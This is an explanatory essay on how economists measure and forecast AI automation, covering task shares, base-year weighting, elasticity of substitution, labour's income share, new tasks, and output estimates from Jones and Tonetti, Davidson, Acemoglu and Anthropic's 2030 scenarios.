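Farming is a very small part of the US economy by today's weights. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy* puts farm output at 0.8% of US GDP in 2023, and the agency counted 1.4% of jobs on farms in 2020. Another of its reports says farm and ranch employees earn about $40 billion. That is roughly 0.4% of the $9.4 trillion in wages used in the Iceberg Index, though it excludes self-employed farmers.

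OpenAI's definition could exclude the tractor because it requires "highly autonomous" systems and a tractor needs a driver. But the autonomy requirement doesn't determine which year's work a system would have to do.

### Why cheap tasks lose their weight

Farming's share of the economy fell largely because machines made food cheap. If the price of grain falls by 90% and people buy twice as much, they spend 80% less on it and can spend the savings on things that are still expensive to make.

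How far spending falls depends on the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, economists call the tasks complements. Jones and Tonetti give this formula for the share of income that goes to a group of tasks $j$:

$$s_j = \frac{P_jY_j}{PY} = \alpha_j\left(\frac{Y_j}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Here $Y_j$ and $P_j$ are the quantity and price of the work done, $Y$ and $P$ are the quantity and price of the economy's total output, $\alpha_j$ is the importance of the tasks, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. When $\sigma$ is below one, the exponent is negative, so the tasks' share of income falls as their output grows relative to everything else.

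Suppose a group of tasks earns 20% of income, and AI then doubles their output relative to total output. With an elasticity of 0.5, their share falls to 10%. With 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, it falls to 4%. With an elasticity of one, the share stays at 20%, and with an elasticity of two, it rises to 28%. A task therefore loses weight as it gets cheaper only if it and other work are poor substitutes for each other. Farming also declined because people spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer, an effect the formula leaves out.

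Computers seem to have followed the same path as farming. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti take the falling share as evidence that the elasticity is below one.

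The fall is good evidence that a technology can spread everywhere without earning a large share of national income. It is weaker evidence for any particular elasticity, because the share first rose while businesses were finding new uses for computers. The statistics were published in 2024, so they miss most of the spending on AI data centres.

In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) argues that people spend most on what the economy does badly. A farm earns about 10 cents for a pound of maize kernels, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around $4. The difference pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and shops, which all still need a lot of human labour. If he is right, an automation share that uses weights from the current year's economy will always give a low weight to whatever machines do best.

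### How much machines have taken over since 1950

The farming argument also applies to more recent times. The table compares Jones and Tonetti's estimates of the share of tasks that machines did in US private business with the shares of income that went to capital and labour.

| Year | Tasks automated | Income to capital | Income to labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% | 65% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% | 67% |
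| 2000 | 72% | 33% | 67% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% | 58% |

People did 67% of the tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so machines took over 72% of what people were doing in 1950. If a forecaster in 1950 had chosen "half of all the tasks people now do" as a milestone, the economy would have reached it between 1975 and 2000, before anyone had built a useful chatbot.

As the discussion of weights explained, these shares are an AI research tool's estimates, which is one reason for caution. Jones and Tonetti asked it for tasks that people could do in principle and that the industry carried out both in 1950 and today. In a second prompt, they asked what fraction of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. Another reason for caution is that this fixed list leaves out work that has appeared since 1950, so the 81% isn't a share of everything businesses do now.

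The published prompts also contain mistakes. The one for the car industry specifies 100 tasks, while the paper describes lists of 150. It also refers to the fraction of "farms" that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from a prompt about agriculture. These mistakes may not have affected the answers much. A bigger problem is that Jones and Tonetti haven't yet repeated the exercise to see how much the answers vary. They plan to, and they label the whole paper preliminary.

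Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did less than half of the tasks in agriculture in 1950, which is hard to reconcile with records showing that the labour needed per acre of wheat had already fallen by over 90% by 1930. This may be partly because wheat was easier to mechanise than cotton, fruit or livestock. Giving each task equal weight could also matter, since a farm still has to manage workers and sell its crop after machines have taken over the tasks that used to fill most of the day.

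Errors in these shares affect the paper's other results. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation was half as fast as the AI tool reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. In an earlier draft, they reported the same headline task shares but a much larger effect of automation on growth, because they assumed a higher elasticity.

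Their most useful measure for forecasters may be the automation rate, which doesn't rely on a single base year. It is the fraction of the tasks people still do that machines take over each year:

$$x = \frac{\text{increase in the automated share during the year}}{1 - \text{automated share}}$$

If machines do 80% of tasks and take over one more percentage point in a year, the automation rate is 1 ÷ 20, or 5% of the tasks people still did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this rate has averaged 1.7% a year in private business since 1950. Among the sectors they studied, it ranged from 1.6% in retail to 4.2% in computer manufacturing.

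### Whether to measure before or after the economy adjusts

ParrotRobot would apply OpenAI's definition to the economy after it has adjusted to AI. AI would count as AGI only if it could still do more than half of the valuable work in that economy. ParrotRobot expects that more than 50% of GDP would then go to AI and far less than 50% to workers.

Another LessWrong user, robo, replied that it is more informative to use today's values. If someone in 1800 could telephone 2025 and ask how much of the economy was devoted to mechanised farming, the answer would be tiny. The answer for top hats would be tiny too, and the caller might conclude that neither would matter much to humanity.

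The best case for using today's values, which robo added later, is that AI might do all remote work "too cheap to meter" while human manual work stays valuable. Suppose people earn half of all wages at computers and half doing manual work, and AI takes over all the computer work at almost no cost. Measured by the old wages, AI has automated 50% of work. After prices adjust, almost everything people still pay for would be work AI can't do. AI might then earn 1% of national income, far from ParrotRobot's threshold, even though it had replaced every office worker.

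ParrotRobot accepts this result, arguing that people in that world wouldn't say they had AGI because AI obviously couldn't do most of the work they saw around them. That may be how people would talk, but it would be odd for a forecast to treat the disappearance of all paid office work as a minor event.

ParrotRobot's best argument against using today's values is that slow, ordinary progress would eventually pass the test. People could build more and more software over 50 years until it did half of today's tasks, without it ever feeling as though AGI had arrived. Jones and Tonetti's figures support this. At 1.7% a year, machines would automate half of the tasks people do now in about 41 years, even if AI did not change the trend.

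AI can also fail the adjusted test by becoming too efficient. Suppose firms pay people $100 billion a year for some kind of work. If AI does the same work for 10% less, it earns $90 billion. If AI later does the work for 1% of what people charged, and firms buy five times as much, it earns only $5 billion. AI's income could therefore reach 50% of GDP when AI is slightly cheaper than people, then fall below 50% as AI improves. That income would also depend on competition, since a company with no rivals could keep charging nearly as much as human workers do.

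ParrotRobot also treats earning more than half of income as equivalent to doing more than half of tasks. The two are equivalent in a simple model where all tasks are equally important and the elasticity is one, so that each task keeps the same share of income however cheap it gets, but not when tasks are complements. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates for 2023, machines did 81% of tasks but capital received only 42% of income.

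A fixed, recent base year seems better for most forecasts. Forecasters can look up today's wages, but to use the adjusted measure they would have to predict prices in an economy that AI had already transformed. A definition with no base year is worse because, as AI makes some work cheap, "most economically valuable work" can come to mean whatever AI still can't do.

The objection about slow progress is easier to answer, because a milestone can specify a period as well as a percentage. Davidson, for example, forecasts how long AI will take to get from 20% to 100%. Fifty years of ordinary software development would then count as a very slow takeoff. The adjusted measure is still right for some questions, such as how much of national income will go to the owners of AI.

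### Why a steady labour share proves little

Labour's share of national income might look like a simpler milestone, because governments already publish it and nobody has to list tasks or decide which ones AI can do. One might expect that share to collapse if machines were taking over most work.

Automating work that once made up most of the economy may barely reduce labour's share of income today, as farming shows. According to Benjamin Jones, farming employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs under 2% today, but workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. Suppose farming once made up 75% of the economy and now makes up 1%, and workers get two-thirds of the income in every industry. If machines took over all the remaining farm work and workers earned nothing from it, labour's share of national income would fall only from 66.7% to 66%.

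Automation affects labour's share of income in two opposing ways. When machines take over a new task, income moves from workers to the owners of the machines. When machines get better at tasks they already do, those tasks get cheaper and, if tasks are complements, income moves back towards the work that people still do. If the two effects are about equal, the labour share stays steady however much work machines take over.

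The table of estimates since 1950 fits this account. Between 1950 and 2000, the automated share of tasks more than doubled, and labour's share of income rose by two percentage points. By 2023, people did 19% of the tasks and received 58% of the income, so an average human task earned about six times as much as an average automated one, whereas in 1950 they earned about the same. If the AI tool's estimates of automation are too high, the contrast is smaller, but farming records, which don't rely on an AI tool, show the same pattern.

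The labour share is just as unreliable for comparing industries. Computer manufacturing was the most automated industry Jones and Tonetti studied, yet capital received about 46% of its income in 2017, compared with about 66% in agriculture in 2021.

Nor is it clear which way the labour share would move in future. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases:

- If machines eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100%.
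- If people always have to do 3% of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero and workers receive all the income, although machines do the other 97% of tasks.
- If the tasks left to people dwindle towards zero but never quite run out, capital's share stays a little over a third, close to its historical level.

Other models also produce very different results. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia find that capital's share approaches 100% if machines improve at the next task in line as quickly as at the tasks they already do. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new kinds of human work appear, or about 60% if enough appear to offset automation. These results follow from the models' assumptions and aren't evidence about which outcome is likely.

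The labour share is little use as a milestone until automation is almost complete, because a share of 60% is compatible with machines doing a third of tasks or 97%. A share close to zero would be strong evidence that machines could do nearly everything people pay for.

### The estimate that people do 4% of today's work

One rough estimate circulating online uses an even earlier yardstick, 1700. It measures all work in units of what an average worker could do in a year then. About 4 billion people work today, and the estimate counts everything else that does work as equivalent to 100 billion workers from 1700. By this estimate, people do about 4% of the total (4 ÷ 104).

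The estimate is based partly on growth since 1900. Human labour grew about 2.5 times between 1900 and 2020 while total economic work grew about 16 times, so the estimate attributes most of the extra work to machines. But this credits machines with nearly every improvement in output per worker, including those from education, better crops or better management. Olmstead warns that farmers today have far more education and skill than those of 1900, so an hour of their labour isn't equivalent to an hour of farm labour then.

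The growth figures also imply that people did only about a quarter of all work in 1900. That seems low, even allowing for horses and steam engines, because 38% of American workers were still on farms and the petrol tractor was less than ten years old.

The bigger problem is deciding how many workers a machine counts as. Benjamin Jones estimates that his smartphone can do about 500 billion multiplications of four-digit numbers in the minute a person needs for one. By that standard, one phone does the work of 500 billion people, five times the estimate's total for all the world's machines, and humanity's share drops below 1%. But nobody would have hired 500 billion people to multiply. Phones do so much arithmetic only because it costs almost nothing, so valuing it at the old cost of human labour greatly exaggerates how much work phones took from people.

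The 4% is better understood as a rough measure of how much more the world produces per worker than in 1700. It doesn't show that people have little left to do, because total output can grow while human work stays the same. If machines did ten times as much as they do now, the human share would fall from 4% to 0.4% even if all 4 billion people kept their jobs.

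## New tasks and the changing total

An automation share can change without any change in AI, because the economy keeps gaining tasks. Suppose AI can do 50 of the 100 tasks in an economy, and people then take up 50 new ones. If AI can't do any of the new tasks, the share falls from 50% to 33% (50 of 150). If it can do all of them, the share rises to 67% (100 of 150). In both cases, the share of the original 100 tasks stays at 50%.

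Choosing a base year settles which list of tasks to use, but someone still has to decide which tasks count as new. A task is new if its output is something nobody produced before, such as a repaired computer. A farmer who switches from a plough to a tractor is still tilling the soil, so that is an old task done in a new way. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) makes a similar distinction between a better drill, which makes workers more productive at something they already do, and computers, which also created new work in programming. But it also counts a finer division of labour as a source of new tasks, which makes the distinction less clear. A hospital that divides one nurse's work among three specialists has three narrower jobs, but perhaps no new work.

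### The race between automation and new tasks

The best-known model of new tasks comes from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, who published it in 2018. They line up tasks from oldest to newest and number them from $N-1$ to $N$. Machines do every task up to $I$ and people do the rest, so the automated share is

$$I-(N-1) = I-N+1$$

Automation raises $I$. Adding a new task raises $N$ and removes the oldest task from the list, so the total is always one. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) uses the same rule, under which each new task for people makes an equal amount of automatable work obsolete.

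If $I$ and $N$ rise by the same amount, the automated share stays constant, even as machines learn to do more tasks. Suppose $N$ is 10 and $I$ is 9.4, so machines do 40% of tasks. If both rise by 0.6, machines can do every task on the original list, which ended at 10, but their share of the current list is still 10 − 10.6 + 1, or 40%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call workers' loss of income to automation the displacement effect. The reinstatement effect is their term for the income workers regain from new tasks that people do better than machines. Models differ on whether new tasks also make the economy richer. Acemoglu and colleagues expect new tasks to raise productivity. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes new tasks are only as productive as the automated ones, so income moves from capital to labour with little direct effect on output.

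The formula doesn't require $N$ to rise as fast as $I$. In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement had sped up over the previous three decades and reinstatement had weakened, which helped explain why employment was growing more slowly. They inferred both effects from industry statistics without observing tasks directly.

Acemoglu and colleagues later compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as age and gender, between 1980 and 2016. When automation took 10% of a group's tasks, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per adult by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. New tasks therefore seem to strongly affect which groups prosper, but comparisons between groups can't show how much new tasks raised wages or employment across the whole economy.

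### How much work is new since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to count new work. It estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles the Census Bureau had added to its records since 1940. The figure was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The titles come from an index that census staff use to sort the job descriptions people write on their forms. If staff keep seeing a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The index gained "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Technician, wind turbine" in 2010. Autor and colleagues compared each edition with the one before, using software and a lot of manual checking to remove rewordings of existing titles. For example, they didn't count "Software applications developer"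 because "Software developer" was already listed.

The Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title, so the 60% is an estimate based on shares of titles. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and it employs a million people, the method assigns 400,000 of them to new work. Autor and colleagues checked this against full census records for 1940 and found that occupations with more new titles had more people in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional. The method may therefore overstate employment in titles that have only just appeared.

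Estimates for single decades vary a lot. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that, in the data behind *New Frontiers*, 3.8% of work in 1990 was in titles added during the 1980s, and 11.4% of work in 2000 was in titles added during the 1990s. The economist Jeffrey Lin's earlier study used a different baseline for each decade and estimated new work at 8.2% in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000. The two sets of estimates differ even on which decade produced more new work, so the 60% figure is better evidence that new work is common than of how fast it appears.

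The figure also counts job titles, though people often quote it as if it counted tasks. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but waiters had been recommending wine long before then. Autor and colleagues say new work often involves new expertise in an existing activity or a niche that has grown, and only sometimes a fundamentally new human endeavour. Tasks also change while a job's title stays the same, so Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, used a language model to write a new description of each census occupation's tasks for every decade from 1850 to 2010.

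For forecasters of automation, the study's most important gap is that it covers only human workers. Autor and colleagues couldn't measure new tasks that went straight to machines, so the 60% doesn't show what fraction of all new tasks went to people. It also doesn't show how much of the work of 1940 has disappeared, because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete job titles.

The study does suggest that automation doesn't create new work by itself. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of what workers do and what their occupations produce. They classed a patent for automatic mail processing as automation because it resembled the tasks of mail handlers, and a patent for strengthening fingernails as augmentation because it matched the services of nail technicians. Augmentation could increase demand for what those workers offer. New job titles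 tended to appear in occupations with many augmentation patents, while automation patents didn't predict them. A forecaster therefore has no good reason to assume that $N$ will speed up just because AI speeds up $I$.

### New procedures for old tasks

Jones and Tonetti treat new work in the opposite way. Their list of tasks is fixed, so it can include only things people have always done, such as tilling the soil. Innovation adds new procedures for these tasks. Farmers once tilled by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now till with a GPS-guided tractor. Producers use whichever procedure is cheapest, so in the model a new procedure only raises productivity at an old task.

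They chose this approach partly because their tasks are weak links, so a shortage of any one holds back total output. In such a model, adding tasks can make an economy poorer. Suppose 30 workers each produce one unit a day, and a finished product needs one unit of each task. With two tasks they make 15 products a day, but with three they make only ten. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this problem because their new tasks replace old ones.

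Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new products that require new tasks to make. They set it aside because it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, though they think it would be worth exploring.

"Repair the computer" is a task that didn't always exist, and it shows where the two approaches differ. Suppose an office had ten equal tasks in 1950, and computers now do six of them while a technician repairs the computers. If repair is a new task, the current list has 11 tasks and the automation share is 6 ÷ 11, or about 55%. If repair belongs to an old task such as "maintain the equipment", which someone once did for typewriters, the list still has ten tasks and the share is 60%.

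A third possibility is that repair is just part of keeping accounts by computer. The office then needs a person to keep its accounts, even though that task is listed as fully automated. Jones and Tonetti's model can't easily represent that person, because it treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task.

How many tasks count as new depends on how broadly the old ones are described. Almost nothing is new if the list includes "maintain equipment" and "communicate with others", but with a narrow enough list, every software update creates new tasks. A fixed list is sensible for explaining past growth but less useful for predicting employment, since a computer technician has a job whichever heading the work is listed under.

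### New work from AI so far

Some of the best evidence on new tasks comes from a Danish survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including teachers, journalists and software developers (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*). About 8% of chatbot users said chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, rising to about 17% where employers promoted the technology. Some workers who had never used a chatbot also reported new tasks because of chatbots.

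The new tasks included checking AI output, writing policies on AI use and producing content. Producing content seems to be an old task done in a new way, since journalists and marketers drafted text long before chatbots. Writing AI policies is more plausibly new. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours, ruling out average changes of more than 2%. The survey dates from late 2024, so it covers chatbots and provides little evidence about the AI agents of 2026.

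Other evidence is weaker. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) finds that German tax advisers who expected more automation were also more likely to expect new tasks, but expectations are weaker evidence than records of what happened. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lists emerging roles such as AI workflow designer and clinical AI supervisor. It also estimates that if AI displaced 58,000 positions, 29,000 to 46,000 new ones would follow. That range comes from applying historical ratios of 50% to 80%, so it assumes that AI will create about as many jobs per job displaced as earlier technologies did.

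Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, looked for new work in US data on job creation and losses up to the first quarter of 2026. They found no clear difference in either between industries more and less exposed to language models. They note that their model predicts this result at the pace firms have adopted AI, and that the data would look the same if AI had not affected payrolls. Some studies find that people are starting 10% to 20% more businesses in industries where AI can help with founding one, though a new business can employ people in familiar jobs.

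Official statistics may also be slow to record new work. The 11.4% figure is for 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Esposito and Zhang argue that payroll records show job losses promptly but new kinds of work late, so the records can exaggerate displacement for years. This lag is a good reason not to conclude that AI creates no new work, but it isn't evidence that AI creates any.

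### Whether AI would do the new tasks too

All of this matters much less if AI can do new tasks as soon as they appear. The main argument that people will keep getting new tasks is that machines have taken over work for two centuries and people have kept finding more. New tasks also come with few examples for AI to learn from and no settled standard of good work, whereas a person can often work out what to do by asking colleagues. Some new tasks may exist only because someone wants a human to do them, such as taking responsibility for an AI system's decisions.

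The opposing argument is that AI could compete for the new jobs as well as the old ones if it can learn most kinds of work. A combine harvester displaced farm workers but couldn't compete with them for jobs repairing computers. Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, argues that progress may weaken the force that has always created demand for displaced workers elsewhere. He expects any end of work to be a gradual "withering". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do*, he also warns against relying on fixed lines between what machines can and can't do, because the line between routine and nonroutine tasks has already failed.

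The history of new job titles partly supports Susskind's side. If new work is mostly new expertise in existing activities, AI that has mastered those activities may have little left to learn. A solar electrician, for instance, needs all the knowledge of an ordinary electrician plus some extra skills. The shortage of examples is a reason to expect a delay, but probably not a permanent human advantage. Work that customers or the law reserve for people is a stronger exception.

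Suppose new tasks replace a fraction $g$ of the list each year, people do each one at first, and AI takes $L$ years to learn it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's setup, once AI has caught up with all older tasks,

$$\text{share of tasks left to people} = g \times L$$

as long as the result is below one. If job titles are a rough guide to tasks, 60% over 78 years is about 0.8% a year. With a delay of 50 years, people would do 40% of tasks, but with a delay of five years they would do only 4%. Faster innovation could offset some of this. If AI raised the rate of new tasks to 5% a year and still took five years to learn each one, people would do 25%.

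A milestone of 100% therefore means different things on different lists. On a fixed list such as Davidson's, AI could reach 100% while people still did tasks created later. On the current list, AI can't stay at 100% unless it can do each new task as soon as it appears. An AI that needed a year to learn new tasks would stay at about 99%, even if it could do every task that existed a year earlier.

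An automated share of 100% is harder to reverse in Jones and Tonetti's model than in Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Jones and Tonetti treat everything new as a procedure for an existing task, so people could regain work only if a human procedure became cheaper than the machine's. They rule this out by assuming that tasks never return from machines to people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, one new task that people do better than machines is enough to bring the share back below 100%.

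Forecasters who want 100% to mean the end of human work could add a time limit to the definition, such as requiring that AI can do any new task within a year after the task appears. The survey question about machines doing "every task" has no such limit and doesn't specify which year's tasks count, so two researchers who agree about AI could give very different dates because they disagree about new work.

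## How much output grows when a given share is automated

If AI automated a third of all work, economic output could rise by a fifth or could more than triple under the same kind of model. The result depends mainly on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and on whether the people AI replaces move to other tasks.

### Output as a combination of tasks

Jones and Tonetti trace task-based growth models to Joseph Zeira, who published one in 1998, and to Acemoglu and Restrepo. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the approach to AI, which they treat as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. They concluded that the tasks left to people could hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

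The model starts with a single task, which people or machines can do. If $L_i$ people and $K_i$ machines work on task $i$, its output is

$$Y_i = \psi_{\ell i} L_i + \psi_{ki} K_i$$

where $\psi_{\ell i}$ is how much one person produces and $\psi_{ki}$ how much one machine produces. Firms use whichever is cheaper. The outputs of all the tasks then combine into the output of the whole economy:

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

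Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When $\sigma$ is below one, tasks are weak links, and total output stays finite even if some of them are in unlimited supply.

A hypothetical publisher has 50 staff, ten on each of five equally important tasks: commissioning, editing, design, marketing and sales. Each person does one unit of work a month. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, total output is five divided by the sum of one over each task's output, or 5 ÷ (5 × 1/10) = 10. If AI supplies unlimited editing, the term for editing falls to zero and output rises by 25%, to 5 ÷ (4 × 1/10) = 12.5. If the ten editors then move in equal numbers to the other four tasks, each task has 12.5 people and output rises by another 25%, to 15.6.

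### Davidson's upper and lower bounds

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* counts both gains. Suppose AI automates a share $x$ of tasks and the people who did them move to the rest. Each remaining task then has $1/(1-x)$ times as many people as before.

The lower bound assumes that AI does just enough of the automated tasks to keep pace with the others. Every task's output rises by the same factor, so total output does too:

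$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \frac{1}{1-x}$$

For the upper bound, AI does unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, and only the remaining tasks limit output. Davidson writes the exponent in the model, $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$, as $\rho$ and sets it at −0.5. This gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left[(1-x)\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = \left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1-\frac{1}{\rho}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{3}$$

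| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by at least | Output multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

Even the lower bound requires AI to do more of the automated task than people did. At the publisher, the editors did ten units of editing a month, and AI has to do 12.5 for output to rise by 25%. If AI could do only ten, the publisher would do best to spread the editors over all five tasks, including editing, and output would rise by 20%.

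The bounds also assume that labour is the only input. If labour receives half of world output and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is one, 25% more labour would raise output by about 12%. This is close to Davidson's estimate of 10% for automating 20% of cognitive tasks.

### Why Jones and Tonetti get a smaller gain

Jones and Tonetti make AI infinitely productive at some tasks and leave the output of all the others unchanged. If the automated tasks earned a share $s$ of GDP beforehand, output rises by a factor of

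$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

They apply this to everything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they take to be half of all paid work. Since labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, $s$ is one third. With an elasticity of 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by about 19% (they give 18%). It rises by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and more than triples with 0.75. Software is 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with 0.3.

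Comparing this formula with Davidson's requires converting his parameter $\rho$ into an elasticity, $\sigma$. A $\rho$ of −0.5 means that $\sigma$ is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds, which makes Jones and Tonetti's exponent two. Davidson's exponent is three because he also moves the displaced workers to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by another $1/(1-x)$. The table shows how much this difference matters in a labour-only economy where AI does a third of the work in unlimited amounts.

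| Elasticity | Displaced workers produce nothing | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Two-thirds | 2.25 times | 3.38 times |

Jones and Tonetti's main result is in the top left of the table and Davidson's upper bound is in the bottom right. The two differ in the elasticity and in whether workers move, and neither difference alone explains the gap. Raising only the elasticity, to two-thirds, would increase the gain from 19% to 125%, and only moving the workers would increase it from 19% to 78%.

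Moving workers to the remaining tasks raises output less when some of those tasks need machines instead of people. In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI replaces half of the workforce, and the remaining two-thirds of GDP is split equally between labour and capital. If the displaced workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks and capital stayed the same, output would rise by about 48% with an elasticity of 0.3 and double with an elasticity of 0.5.

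Some of the disagreement also comes from what "all cognitive tasks" means, since Davidson's definition covers far more than remote work. If it covered all paid work, $s$ would be two-thirds, and Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a gain of 60% at an elasticity of 0.3 without reallocating any workers.

The 19% is better understood as the direct effect of cheap cognitive work than as a forecast, since it seems unlikely that half the workforce would produce nothing for long. Jones and Tonetti call the calculation a warm-up exercise, and people move between tasks in their full model. But Davidson's assumption that everyone moves is also too simple, because some workers, such as an editor retraining as an electrician, may be less productive in their new jobs.

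The evidence on the elasticity between tasks is indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. They argue that the elasticity in those studies is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, because capital can also replace labour by taking over new tasks. One review of these studies puts the average at 0.3, while two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. As an upper bound, the review's average would rule out Davidson's value of two-thirds, but the highest estimates just allow it. All these estimates come from past changes far smaller than an unlimited supply of cognitive work, so they are weak evidence for either side in the extreme cases.

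### Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1% in ten years

AI that makes tasks only somewhat cheaper has a much smaller effect, and the elasticity hardly matters. A result known as Hulten's theorem gives the approximate gain in productivity:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of GDP in affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu used this rule to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues suggested that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks by value. Acemoglu assumed that only 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, which left 4.6%. Early experiments with chatbots suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour was a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6%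 by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the ten years.

This is the total for the whole decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. In *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese article on the economics of AI, 梁 (2026) compares this annual rate with typical US productivity growth without AI, which has been 1% to 1.5% a year.

The rule is sound for small savings, but its inputs are questionable. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision and is probably too low now that many firms share the same general-purpose models. The experiments also tested early chatbots, which helped people with tasks instead of doing the tasks on their own.

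The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method but questioned some of his inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that the pair estimated AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 7% over a decade, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure. An average saving of 25% on tasks worth 28% of GDP would be enough to produce that gain. Their disagreement with Acemoglu is therefore about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each, not about weak links.

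Hulten's rule becomes inaccurate once the savings are very large. If AI did a third of the economy's work for free, the rule would give a gain of 33% at any elasticity, while Jones and Tonetti's formula would give 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5.

### How Anthropic's scenarios use task shares

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, uses task shares as its main input. It presents three scenarios for 2030, without estimates of how likely each one is. It weights tasks by their share of US labour income in 2024 and sets the elasticity at 0.5.

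The share of all tasks that AI performs is the product of two numbers, one for capability and one for deployment. The first is the share of tasks that AI affects. The second is how much of the work in those tasks people actually do with AI or hand over to it.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
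| Share of all tasks AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Economy-wide productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The productivity gains follow almost directly from Hulten's rule. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12% of tasks, labour receives 60% of income, and the gain on each task is 0.45 in log terms (57% in the table). The product, 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.45, is 0.032, or about 3%. The modest scenario's 0.7% is almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate because its share of tasks and its savings are close to his.

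GDP rises by more than twice as much as productivity because AI also attracts investment. When AI takes over work from people, firms need more capital, such as computing equipment, and higher returns on capital encourage investors to supply it. By 2030, the capital stock is 14% larger in the substantial scenario and 56% larger in the extreme one than it would have been without AI.

"Performs" includes work that people do with AI's help. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all work and does 90% of that share alone, so it fully automates 27% of the economy's tasks. A headline could correctly describe this scenario as AI affecting 80% of cognitive work, performing 48% of cognitive work, performing 30% of all work or automating 27% of all work. Someone who put these figures straight into a formula would get a different output gain from each.

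The scenarios also account for the difficulty of moving workers between jobs, which Davidson's bounds do not. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher.

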